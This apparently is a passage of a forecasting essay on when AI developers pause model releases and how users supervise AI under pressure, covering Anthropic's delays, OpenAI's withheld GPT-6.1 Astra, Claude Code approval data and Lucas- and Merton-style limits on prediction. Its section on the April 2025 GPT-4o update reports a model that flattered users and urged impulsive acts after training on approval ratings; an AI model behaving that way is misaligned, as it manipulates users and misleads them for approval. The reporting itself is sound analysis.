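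Anthropic's waiting period for new models is good evidence that competition still limits how much a developer will do alone. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model to help develop later ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If he thinks 60 days is the right minimum, the most natural explanation for Anthropic's shorter wait is that it doesn't want to hold back while its rivals carry on. Anthropic may instead have started with a shorter period because the idea is new and it wants to see how well it works.

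The sceptic is therefore partly right. The cases show that a developer can slow down alone, but not that any developer would give up its place near the front. Nothing in 2026 tested whether a leading company would stop for a year while its rivals overtook it.

### Reputation, regulation and share sales

Another explanation is that the companies wanted to look responsible, and critics could cite several facts to support it. Alberto reports that some people saw Amodei's September essay as a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share sale, for which the company had already submitted a confidential draft filing. OpenAI faced a Senate hearing on rogue agents in the same week that it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In August, members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). OpenAI had also told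 the White House about its plans for Astra while officials were working out how to evaluate models before release.

Developers could also benefit from the laws they ask for. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that regulating frontier developers, which have large legal teams, would let these incumbents write the rules and keep newcomers out.

The timing of the share sale doesn't fit this explanation well. Anthropic went public on 19 November and announced its delay 11 days later, after it had collected the money. If it had wanted to attract buyers with the delay, it would have announced the delay before the sale. But Anthropic could also have kept quiet until then for fear of putting buyers off, so the timing doesn't prove that it was indifferent to investors. Some of its investors also wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, while another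 found them credible, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI had no share sale to promote in 2026, since Altman had ruled one out for the year.

On regulation, Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness* reports that President Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". After that, a company trying to please the White House had little reason to announce a slowdown, though it might still have wanted to please Congress, the courts or its own staff.

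The main problem with the reputation explanation is that a pause in any month of the second half of 2026 would have looked well timed, because there was nearly always a hearing, bill, lawsuit or share sale within a few weeks. Testing the explanation would require showing that pauses clustered around such events more than they would by chance, and five cases are too few for that. Reputation may well have influenced how the companies described their decisions, but GPT-6.1 Astra's failed tests would have been a reason to hold it back even without scrutiny from senators.

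### Which explanation predicts the next case?

The record of incidents and failed tests is the most useful guide to when a pause is likely and at which company. It fits four of the five cases and, unlike general competitive pressure, it changes from month to month. A forecaster should raise the probability of a pause when a developer reports a serious incident involving its most capable models, and raise it further if the developer has a written rule that calls for a pause. The forecaster should keep the probability above zero even when neither condition holds, given the November delay.

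The short delays these pauses caused are a better guide to how long the next one will last. Each time a developer held back or slowed a particular model in 2026, the public could use that model, a safer version of it or a successor within about three months. This happened with Mythos Preview, Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. With Laplace's correction, three out of three gives an 80% chance that it will happen again with the next model withheld by one of these two companies, which is a reasonable starting estimate. The probability should be much lower for a company that can't quickly train a replacement, or for a model whose danger nobody knows how to reduce.

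The reputation explanation mainly helps predict whether a company will announce a delay. Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, so other developers have less reason to fear that investors will punish an announcement. Developers could therefore announce more delays in 2027 even if the total number of delays does not rise.

Anthropic's decision in January will be informative only if it is unexpected. Starting pretraining on schedule would be consistent with every explanation of the delay. But if the company extends the delay by several months while Google and OpenAI keep launching models, it will be much harder to maintain that developers slow down only when they have little to lose.

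### Delays that nobody announced

All of these estimates are based on delays that became public, and some delays don't. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed, a decision he described as painful. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic launched it slightly late. Outsiders learned of this months later from Bloomberg, whose account Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) summarises.

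A forecaster working in March 2025 would have recorded Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an ordinary launch under heavy pressure. There may be many similar cases, particularly short delays, because a company that has not announced a launch date can postpone the launch by a week without anyone noticing. Their absence from the record makes developers look less cautious than they are.

The record also omits cases in which a company overruled its safety staff and launched on time, and this omission biases it in the opposite direction. Suppose a developer's tests raise 20 alarms, and it delays after ten of them and launches on schedule after the other ten, so the true rate of delay is 50%. It announces four of the delays. If journalists discover two of the on-time launches, outsiders see four delays in six cases, or 67%. If journalists discover eight, outsiders see four delays in 12 cases, or 33%.

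Some delays announced as safety measures may also be ordinary delays. Large engineering projects often run late, and a company whose training run had slipped for lack of chips could truthfully say it was using the time to improve security. Outsiders can't check whether a run was already late because they don't know when it was supposed to start. Evaluators working inside the companies could, if developers let them see the original schedules and publish the dates.

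## How do users behave under pressure, and how does that affect releases?

Users of AI compete on speed too. Programmers have to keep up with their colleagues, companies have to keep up with their rivals, and checking a model's output takes time. If hurried users check less, a developer can launch a faulty model without losing many customers. Surveys, experiments and company records from 2025 and 2026 show that users leave a lot of AI output unchecked, but trust, habit and convenience seem to explain this at least as much as pressure does.

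### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers wrote an average of 21 pull requests a month before the order and 44 in April 2026.

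He et al. link a rise in output of only about 10% to the date of the order. Output rose by about another 12% when a developer started using AI tools, and kept growing as the developer used them more. Pressure therefore seems to have raised output mainly by getting developers to adopt the tools.

The extra code went to reviewers, colleagues who read a change before it is added to the codebase. The company's pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

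If these figures share a baseline, humans reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 68/89), but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11). Some of that ninefold rise was due to company policy, since late in the study the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval.

One would expect more bad code to get through, yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is fair, but these measures can miss several kinds of harm:

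- Someone has to notice a fault before undoing it. A security hole can go unnoticed for months, and fewer people were now looking.
- A constant share of a growing total is a growing number. Each developer undid about 1.4 times as many changes as before.
- Code that works but that nobody understands causes trouble only when someone has to modify it, perhaps years later.

Much of the AI-written code was also only a few months old when the study ended. The study is good evidence that a company can double its output without obvious breakage, but weak evidence about failures that are rare or slow to appear.

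The same shift is harder to see in public AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that humans typically reviewed AI-written changes in these projects less often than other changes, by about 8 percentage points. The gap disappears once the analysis weights the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific accounts produce most of it.

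### Letting agents act without approval

A coding agent writes code and runs commands, which can delete data or expose passwords without leaving a trace in the finished program. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user's permission for each command by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests.

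A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. To test attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, though some of that decline may occur because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check. Even so, the low refusal rate suggests that most testers weren't supervising carefully.

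*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The likelier reason is that heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, not that knowing about incidents makes people careless.

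An Anthropic study, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that users let Claude Code run without approval more often the longer they had been using it. Growing trust could explain this, but so could the time people take to find and change the setting. Wu and colleagues point out that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to stop approving every step and start watching for problems, so a forecaster who counts only approvals will overstate how much supervision they have given up.

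### Unchecked output and unapproved tools

Outside programming, most of the evidence comes from surveys, and the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, including 24% who had done so only rarely and 42% who had done so at least sometimes. The full survey covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. TechInformed dates it to November 2024 through January 2025, before coding agents were in wide use.

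*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the opposite. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults, 75% of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking said they checked AI results at least sometimes. Both findings can be true, because the same person may check an answer to a legal question but not a dinner recipe. People also like to appear careful, so the real rate of checking is probably lower.

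Estimates of unapproved AI use vary even more. A Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees at large organisations found that up to a third used AI without oversight from their IT department, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. A Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 American employees found unapproved use among 59% of employees and 93% of executives and senior managers, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. In a third survey, of 1,020 employees, 76% had used AI tools they found themselves, according to HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. But 41% of workers in that survey said their employer had given them no tools, training or guidance, so many of those who found their own tools may not have broken any rule. A forecast that "most employees will use unapproved AI" is therefore too vague to judge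 unless it specifies which survey question will be used.

### Pressure, trust, habit or convenience?

Some workers do blame pressure for how they use AI. TechRound describes a survey in which 39% of British respondents relied on unauthorised AI tools to speed up their work, more than twice the 17% who said they would struggle to meet deadlines without them. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that employees under more strain used AI more complacently, with a correlation of 0.31. Differences in strain therefore account for about 10% of the differences in complacency (0.31² ≈ 0.10), and even that part may not be cause and effect.

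Experiments can separate the causes better. Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and an AI assistant that was sometimes confidently wrong. In one experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle:

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the assistant | 54% | 50% |
| Followed its wrong answers, if they had consulted it | 75% | 72% |
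| Solved the puzzle, with the assistant available | 52% | 39% |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles but did not make them rely more on the assistant. People did rely on it more when they had more trust in AI. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, participants whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer.

Other studies do find an effect of time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, the average weight people gave to the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when they had to hurry, where 0 means ignoring the advice. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) describes hackathon participants who normally checked AI code in small pieces but accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny under time pressure. A deadline plausibly matters more in long projects, where checking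 is a separate step that people can skip, than in a 30-second puzzle.

The evidence is mixed on whether people check AI answers more when they have more to lose. In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. The share of wrong AI answers that participants rejected rose from 20% to 42%. But in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake tended, if anything, to defer more to wrong advice. The feedback may therefore have helped more than the money, though Shaw and Nave introduced both together and can't separate their effects. Programmers get quick feedback when a program crashes but almost none when it has a security hole.

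Convenience and trust are also the reasons people give for not checking AI answers. Some respondents told Kelley and colleagues that they used AI to be quick and that checking was "an extra step". Others said they had checked at first and stopped once the answers proved reliable.

If deadlines were the main reason people don't check, they would check more once the rush was over. If the main reasons are habit and trust, people will keep skipping checks in quiet months, and will probably check even less as models improve. The evidence supports the second forecast for everyday use, but I still expect a team to check less than usual in the last week before a launch.

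### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Developers watch what users like, and in April 2025 this led OpenAI to release a flawed update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company launched the update. The update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed their impression. It went ahead with the launch because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

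The user test was weaker evidence than it seemed. While training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its user tests counted the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to pass, whether or not its answers were good. Flattery also pleases people immediately, while the harm from a bad decision it encourages comes after they have rated the answer.

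Small trials are also bad at finding rare harms. If an update seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial with 5,000 users would include about five such people, and their ratings would barely change the average. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the same rate would mean serious harm to 500,000 people.

OpenAI mentions no rival or deadline in its account, so the case is poor evidence that competitors' launches make a company careless. It is better evidence of a less direct competitive pressure, in which a company that needs to attract and keep users has a reason to trust measures of their approval and discount the concerns of a few experts.

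A forecaster who knew the test results could have predicted the launch, but predicting the withdrawal would have required taking seriously the experts' doubts, which outsiders didn't know about. OpenAI then promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good. In September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra over faults of this kind, which is consistent with that promise.

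### The return of GPT-4o

Users forced a change more directly four months after the flattering update. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and within days OpenAI let subscribers to its $20 plan use the old model again. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman admitted OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some things about GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". The following week, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, he extended access to all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

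Users objected to losing GPT-4o for different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to save the model. About 13% described depending on it for work. Others described losing something like a trusted colleague, or resented that nobody had asked them. Tests of how well GPT-5 solved problems could not have predicted this reaction, because they didn't measure what these users wanted.

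In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, this time with 15 days' notice. TechRadar's *Time to cancel OpenAI sparks fresh fury by retiring GPT-4o model again* describes renewed anger, but OpenAI went ahead on 13 February. A forecast based on the first episode, when OpenAI gave in to protests, would have been wrong.

OpenAI (2026) wrote that newer models now had the warmth and creative support people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate the model's popularity, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users and the total may include everyone else. Even if the total were only 500 million people, 0.1% would be half a million, more than enough for a loud campaign. The volume of protest is therefore a poor guide to what a developer will do. A forecaster should look at how many paying customers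 are affected and whether the developer now has a substitute that most of them accept.

### Why many users are easier to predict than one developer

If each of 10,000 subscribers independently has a 10% chance of cancelling this month, the share who cancel will fall between 9.4% and 10.6% about 95% of the time. If a developer has a 10% chance of withholding its next model, a forecaster who gives the correct 10% will still be badly wrong one time in ten, because the developer will either withhold the model or release it.

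The squared error used in the Brier score averages 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, for the developer and 0.09/10,000, or 0.000009, for the share of subscribers. Individual subscribers are no more predictable than the developer, but the prediction errors mostly cancel out across the group because some people stay who were likely to leave and others leave who were likely to stay.

Forecasters also have far more data on users than on developers. A service with millions of customers can measure its cancellation rate every week, while a leading developer makes perhaps a dozen big release decisions a year. If a forecaster assumes a 10% cancellation rate and the true rate is 15%, the forecast will be wrong however many users there are, but the forecaster can correct it with the next week's data.

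### When users move together

The cancelling out depends on independence, as it did for the chance that at least one developer acts. Let n be the number of users, p each one's chance of cancelling, and ρ the correlation between any two of their decisions, where 0 means that the decisions are unrelated and 1 that they are always the same. The variance of the share who cancel is then

p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

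With 10,000 users, a p of 10% and no correlation, the standard deviation of the share is 0.3 percentage points. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to 3 points, about what it would be with 99 independent users. Adding another million users would hardly reduce it, because the variance due to correlation doesn't shrink as the number of users grows. A correlation this small would be almost impossible to notice between two customers.

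Users' decisions become correlated when the same event reaches all of them at once, as the launch of GPT-5 did. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a large online forum, finds that 27% of posts complained about GPT-5, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations in the period covering the change. Users can also coordinate on purpose. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classifies about 11% of posts from the campaign for GPT-4o, more than 6,000 in all, as being about collective action.

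Users' reactions to a release are hard to predict, but they can be measured soon afterward. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, the shift in opinion during roughly the first nine days after GPT-5's launch correlated at 0.78 with the shift over a much longer period. Forecasters should therefore wait about a week if they can. People who post are not typical customers, though, so cancellations and spending are better evidence where a company publishes them.

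Default settings can change the behavior of even more people, including those who never post. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions to a mode in which an automated check, instead of the user, approves most actions. The change applied to individual subscribers and small teams unless they had fixed a different setting. Anthropic justified it partly on the grounds that users already approved nearly everything. Users' existing habits therefore helped shape a default that changed how many other users worked on a single day.

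A forecast about users can depend on a forecast about one company. Suppose that in July 2026 a forecaster expected 30% of sessions to run without step-by-step approval if the company kept its default setting and 80% if it changed the default, and put the chance of a change at 20%. The weighted average is 40%, but the forecaster didn't expect 40% in either case. Reporting both numbers and the chance of each would be more useful.

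Business users raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because one manager may decide for everyone. Garner Health, a customer of Anthropic, switched all 550 of its employees to the new mode through a central setting. A single decision changed how all of them supervise AI. A developer that sells mostly to large companies has fewer independent customers than users, so its sales are harder to predict.

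## Where do these regularities fail for AI developers and users?

A regularity drawn from past behaviour can become less reliable, or it can start to predict the wrong outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a developer will launch quickly. If the developer appoints a new chief executive whose habits nobody knows, the forecaster should move that estimate closer to 50%. If a new law punishes quick launches, the estimate may have to fall below 50%. Less extreme probabilities are a good response to extra uncertainty, but when the likely outcome has reversed, they only reduce the forecaster's error.

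### A few firms with different rules

Few developers lead the field, so an industry average may not describe any of them. Suppose three of six developers launch 95% of the time when a rival overtakes them and the other three launch 45% of the time, for an average of 70%. A forecaster who uses 70% for all six will have an average Brier score of 0.21, while one who uses each developer's own rate will average 0.15 (lower is better).

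Such differences probably depend partly on who can stop a launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and argue that no structure currently connects them. Suppose competitive pressure raises the chance that a chief executive wants to launch from 60% to 90%. If the executive decides alone, the chance of a launch rises by 30 percentage points. If a safety officer must also agree, and does so half the time regardless of what rivals do, the chance rises by only 15 points, from 30% to 45%.

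Ownership matters too, but its effect is harder to predict. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't force a change of pace. A founder with that much control can ignore competitive pressure as easily as give in to it. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't compare laboratories by ownership or test whether those with vetoes launch less often, so their paper is more useful as a list of things to look up than as evidence of the effect's size.

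A formal veto may also mean little. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers over the bank, which collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each laboratory to name the person who can stop a decision and show that someone has used or tested that power. OpenAI's staff met a version of this standard for training when they halted a run on 20 September 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest counting the decisions that changed after someone objected. This is more informative than counting stops, because frequent stops could mean either alert supervisors or careless work earlier.

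The industry average can mislead a forecast about one developer, but that developer's own record is usually short. A compromise is to treat the average as a few extra cases. If an industry launch rate of 70% counts as five cases and a developer has launched on one of its own four occasions, the forecast is (3.5 + 1)/9, or 50%. Not knowing how a company is governed mostly makes the forecast less certain, but a veto that people actually use can reverse the prediction for that company. A forecaster should therefore be wary when someone with a veto leaves or when a company changes who can overrule whom.

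### Old cases and new conditions

The economist Robert Lucas observed in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that economic forecasters didn't act as if more data always improves a forecast, though in theory it should. They rarely used American figures from before 1947, although annual series going back to 1929 were easy to find. When their models had recently been wrong in one direction, they shifted the next forecast by the average error.

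Lucas thought these habits made sense if the economy's behaviour was drifting. Two other economists, Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, had turned the idea into a method that gives distant observations little weight. An invented developer shows the effect:

| Year | Launches within 60 days of a rival's stronger model | Weight of each case |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 of 5 | 0.125 |
| 2024 | 5 of 5 | 0.25 |
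| 2025 | 3 of 5 | 0.5 |
| 2026 | 1 of 5 | 1 |

Counting every case equally gives a forecast of 14 out of 20, or 70%. Weighting the cases lowers the forecast to 47%, but the 20 weighted cases carry only about as much information as 13 equally weighted ones.

Drift also makes distant forecasts much less certain than near ones. If a developer's launch rate typically moves up or down at random by 10 percentage points a quarter, after a year it will typically be about 20 points from where it started.

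AI developers' circumstances have changed enough to make some past patterns unreliable. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, for example, was a reasonable guide to its stated policy only until February 2026. Government policy can change faster. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how fear of losing to China helped produce strict American controls on chip exports in October 2022. Under President Trump, officials used the same fear to argue for spreading American hardware as widely as possible. A forecaster who had learned that fear of China leads to tighter chip controls would have wrongly expected those officials to argue for tighter controls too.

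Repeated errors in the same direction are a useful warning that a regularity may no longer hold. If a developer really launches 70% of the time, the probability of three delays in a row is only 2.7%. Such a run could still be bad luck, especially if a forecaster is following a dozen developers and notices only the surprising one. Old cases can still be useful, because the incentive to be first to market may be much the same as in 2023 even if different people are deciding. A forecaster who doesn't know which way conditions have moved has reason to make a forecast less certain, but not to reverse it.

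### Policies that change the behaviour behind a pattern

Lucas is best known for a more specific objection. Economists' models showed that output was higher when prices rose faster, and some people concluded that a government could sustain a boom indefinitely by accepting permanent inflation. Lucas explained why this might not work. When a business sees the price of its product rise, it can't immediately tell whether customers want more of it or all prices are rising, so it produces somewhat more.

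Suppose prices usually rise by 2% a year. A rise of 5% is then a surprise of 3 percentage points, and output goes up. If the government aims for 5% every year, businesses come to expect it. The surprise and the extra output disappear, although inflation is still high. The old figures were accurate, but they came from a period when businesses expected 2%.

The same thing could happen to a sign of carefulness in AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish how long each model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. Suppose developers with long reviews have had fewer accidents, so a regulator requires every developer to complete a three-month review. A careless developer could comply while limiting what the reviewers examine, and a long review would then no longer distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect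 laboratories to game both numbers as soon as they matter, and recommend that an outside supervisor keep the logs.

How long people expect a policy to last also affects their response. In Lucas's example of a temporary income tax surcharge, people who expect their income to recover keep up their spending, so they spend a larger share of what is left. A developer facing a three-month ban on launches might keep training so that it has a model ready when the ban ends. Under a permanent licensing system, it might put its training budget into a different product. Its behaviour during the ban would therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour under licensing.

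Lucas thought the problem only occasionally matters for short-term forecasts, and that responses to a rule can be forecast if everyone understands the rule and there is evidence from earlier rules. He objected to predicting responses to policies that a government makes up as it goes along. A new policy can also change the size of an effect without reversing its direction. Lucas calculated that a tax credit for investment could have several times the effect that an earlier study had estimated, though in the same direction.

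Past behaviour is still a sensible starting point for predicting a launch due next month, unless a rule is about to take effect. It becomes less trustworthy when a bill targets the indicator the forecaster has been using, such as review times, test results or launch dates.

### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

A forecast can also change behaviour by itself. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) used the term for a belief that is false at first but causes behaviour that makes it true. In his example, a rumour spreads in 1932 that an imaginary solvent bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. People who spread the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof that they had been right.

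Something similar could happen to the two firms in the earlier example, which is based on the model by Choi and his co-authors. Each firm gains from launching early only if it thinks the chance of its rival launching early is above 80%. If both firms trust a published forecast of 90%, both launch early. If they trust a forecast of 10%, both wait and earn twice as much. A forecast can have this effect only if firms tend to match what they expect their rivals to do, and Fernández Domingos and Han found some evidence that players copied a rival's unsafe moves.

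This makes forecasts hard to grade. When the forecast is exactly 80%, the firms are indifferent between launching and waiting, and each might launch 80% of the time. The forecast would then match the long-run frequency but have an average Brier score of 0.16. A trusted forecast of 0% would persuade both firms to wait and so get a perfect score of zero. Perdomo (2025) proves more generally, in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, that forecasts that influence events can match the frequencies of outcomes while explaining none of the variation in them.

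*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "trackers", who act as they expect others to act, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Bank customers in a panic are trackers, while drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. If enough drivers believe a forecast of heavy traffic, the road will be clear. Two AI firms that would each rather let the other test the market first are also hermits, so a forecast that one will launch encourages the other to wait. The model assumes a very large number of people, each with little effect on the outcome, so it fits an AI company's users better than its rivals.

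### Can a public forecast still be right?

Merton mentioned the opposite case, a prophecy that defeats itself, in a footnote. Suppose that a developer has an 80% chance of launching a model with weak safeguards if nobody publishes a forecast. Officials put more pressure on the developer the higher the published forecast is, so a forecast of P lowers the real chance to 0.8 − 0.5P:

| Published forecast | Real chance after officials respond |
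|---|---|
| 80% | 40% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 53% | 53% |

The 53% forecast is right even after officials have read it. People once thought correct public forecasts were impossible because each correction seems to create a new error. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a correct one exists whenever the outcome has upper and lower limits and responds smoothly to the forecast. For probabilities, a graph of the real chance against the published one shows why. The line starts at or above 0% and ends at or below 100%, so if it has no gaps, it must somewhere meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

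Knowing that a correct forecast exists is much easier than finding it. As Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster has to know how everyone will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. If officials respond half as strongly as expected, the correct forecast is 64%, and if the forecaster published 53%, the real chance would be 67%. Trial and error may not help. Suppose the real chance were 0.9 − 1.2P for a published forecast P, with a minimum of zero. A forecaster who started at 90% and then published each resulting chance as the next forecast would keep alternating between 90% and 0%, although 41% would be correct.

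The proof also makes the strong assumption that people respond smoothly to forecasts. If officials step in only when the forecast chance of a launch is at least 50%, and doing so cuts the actual chance from 80% to 20%, no single forecast is correct, because any forecast below 50% leaves the chance at 80% and any other lowers it to 20%. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who think social life rarely has the smoothness the proof requires. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. In *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) still maintained that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct version.

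Perdomo avoids the gap by letting forecasters randomise. In the example with the 50% threshold, a forecaster could publish 49% half the time and 51% the other half. The forecasts and the outcomes would then both average 50%. This is a technical success but not much use, because the real chance is always either 80% or 20%.

Perdomo's method also needs many cases. Its guaranteed error bound includes a term inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. For one simple check at 95% confidence, that term is 50 percentage points with 12 launches and 1.7 points with 10,000 users. The method might therefore help a company publish forecasts of its customers' behaviour, but it is almost no help in forecasting a year of launches by one developer.

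Most forecasts of AI launches probably don't affect the launches, because the people who decide never see them or don't believe them. A forecast is more likely to change the outcome it predicts if it comes from a source that executives or officials trust and reaches them while they can still act. A forecaster can avoid this by keeping the prediction private until the decision is made, but then it can't serve as a warning. If a published warning leads a developer to cancel a dangerous launch, the forecast will look wrong even though it was worth publishing.

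### Talk of a race with China

Researchers have worried for years that talk of an AI race could create one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race, and warned of weaker safety work and a greater danger of conflict. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes one way talk of a race could lead to a real one. A country that races may convince its opponent that it must race too or be dominated. The paper tentatively concludes that racing serves a country's interests only if the opponent also races. That would put the two countries in much the same position as the two firms that copy each other.

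There is decent evidence that claims of a Chinese race to AGI were exaggerated. Transformer reports that China's main plan for adopting AI doesn't mention AGI, and that its government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

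These sources may well be right about China, but they are not independent enough to count as separate confirmations. *Against racing to AGI* cites Ó hÉigeartaigh on China's intentions, and the Transformer article draws on a paper that its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. The October 2026 paper has three authors, two of whom had also argued against racing in 2025.

There is less evidence that talk of a race has changed anyone's behaviour. Transformer relays an account from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained about the American government's AI Action Plan. The participant said that its opening line, which described a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Talk of a race could become self-fulfilling in this way, but this is one person's complaint. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see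 AI arms race as damaging* describes essays from a Cambridge University project that give a similar warning.

For product launches, the commercial rivalry between American companies matters more. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls much of the US–China story a fiction but says that companies, most of them American, really are racing one another. But a post on the AI Impacts blog distinguishes between people racing and people having incentives that make racing their best choice. An article in Lawfare argues that AI products have few of the network effects that would let an early leader keep its dominance. Choi and his co-authors expect early leaders to have a larger advantage because of user data and customers' switching costs. If the Lawfare article is right, some developers are racing for a lasting dominance that an early lead won't give them,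 and they could slow down once they notice.

The cause of a race matters to forecasters mainly when the rhetoric changes, because a self-fulfilling forecast otherwise still comes true. If commercial advantage drives the race, friendlier speeches will do little to slow it. If mutual fear drives it, credible talks could quickly reverse the prediction. Transformer noted press reports that Washington and Beijing were considering official discussions about AI. The start of such talks would be a reason to revise a forecast about national policy, but a much weaker reason to expect OpenAI to postpone a product. Merton thought people could break the self-fulfilling cycle only by abandoning the original belief, and he doubted that information campaigns alone would persuade them to.

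### Orders and negotiated delays

A government can stop a launch however much the developer wants it. The chance of a launch is then the chance that the company wants to go ahead multiplied by the chance that officials let it. Because officials pay most attention to the most capable models, this can reverse the usual effect of competition:

| | Ordinary model | Model with dangerous hacking abilities |
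|---|---|---|
| Company wants to launch | 70% | 90% |
| Officials allow it, if so | 95% | 30% |
| Chance of a launch | 67% | 27% |

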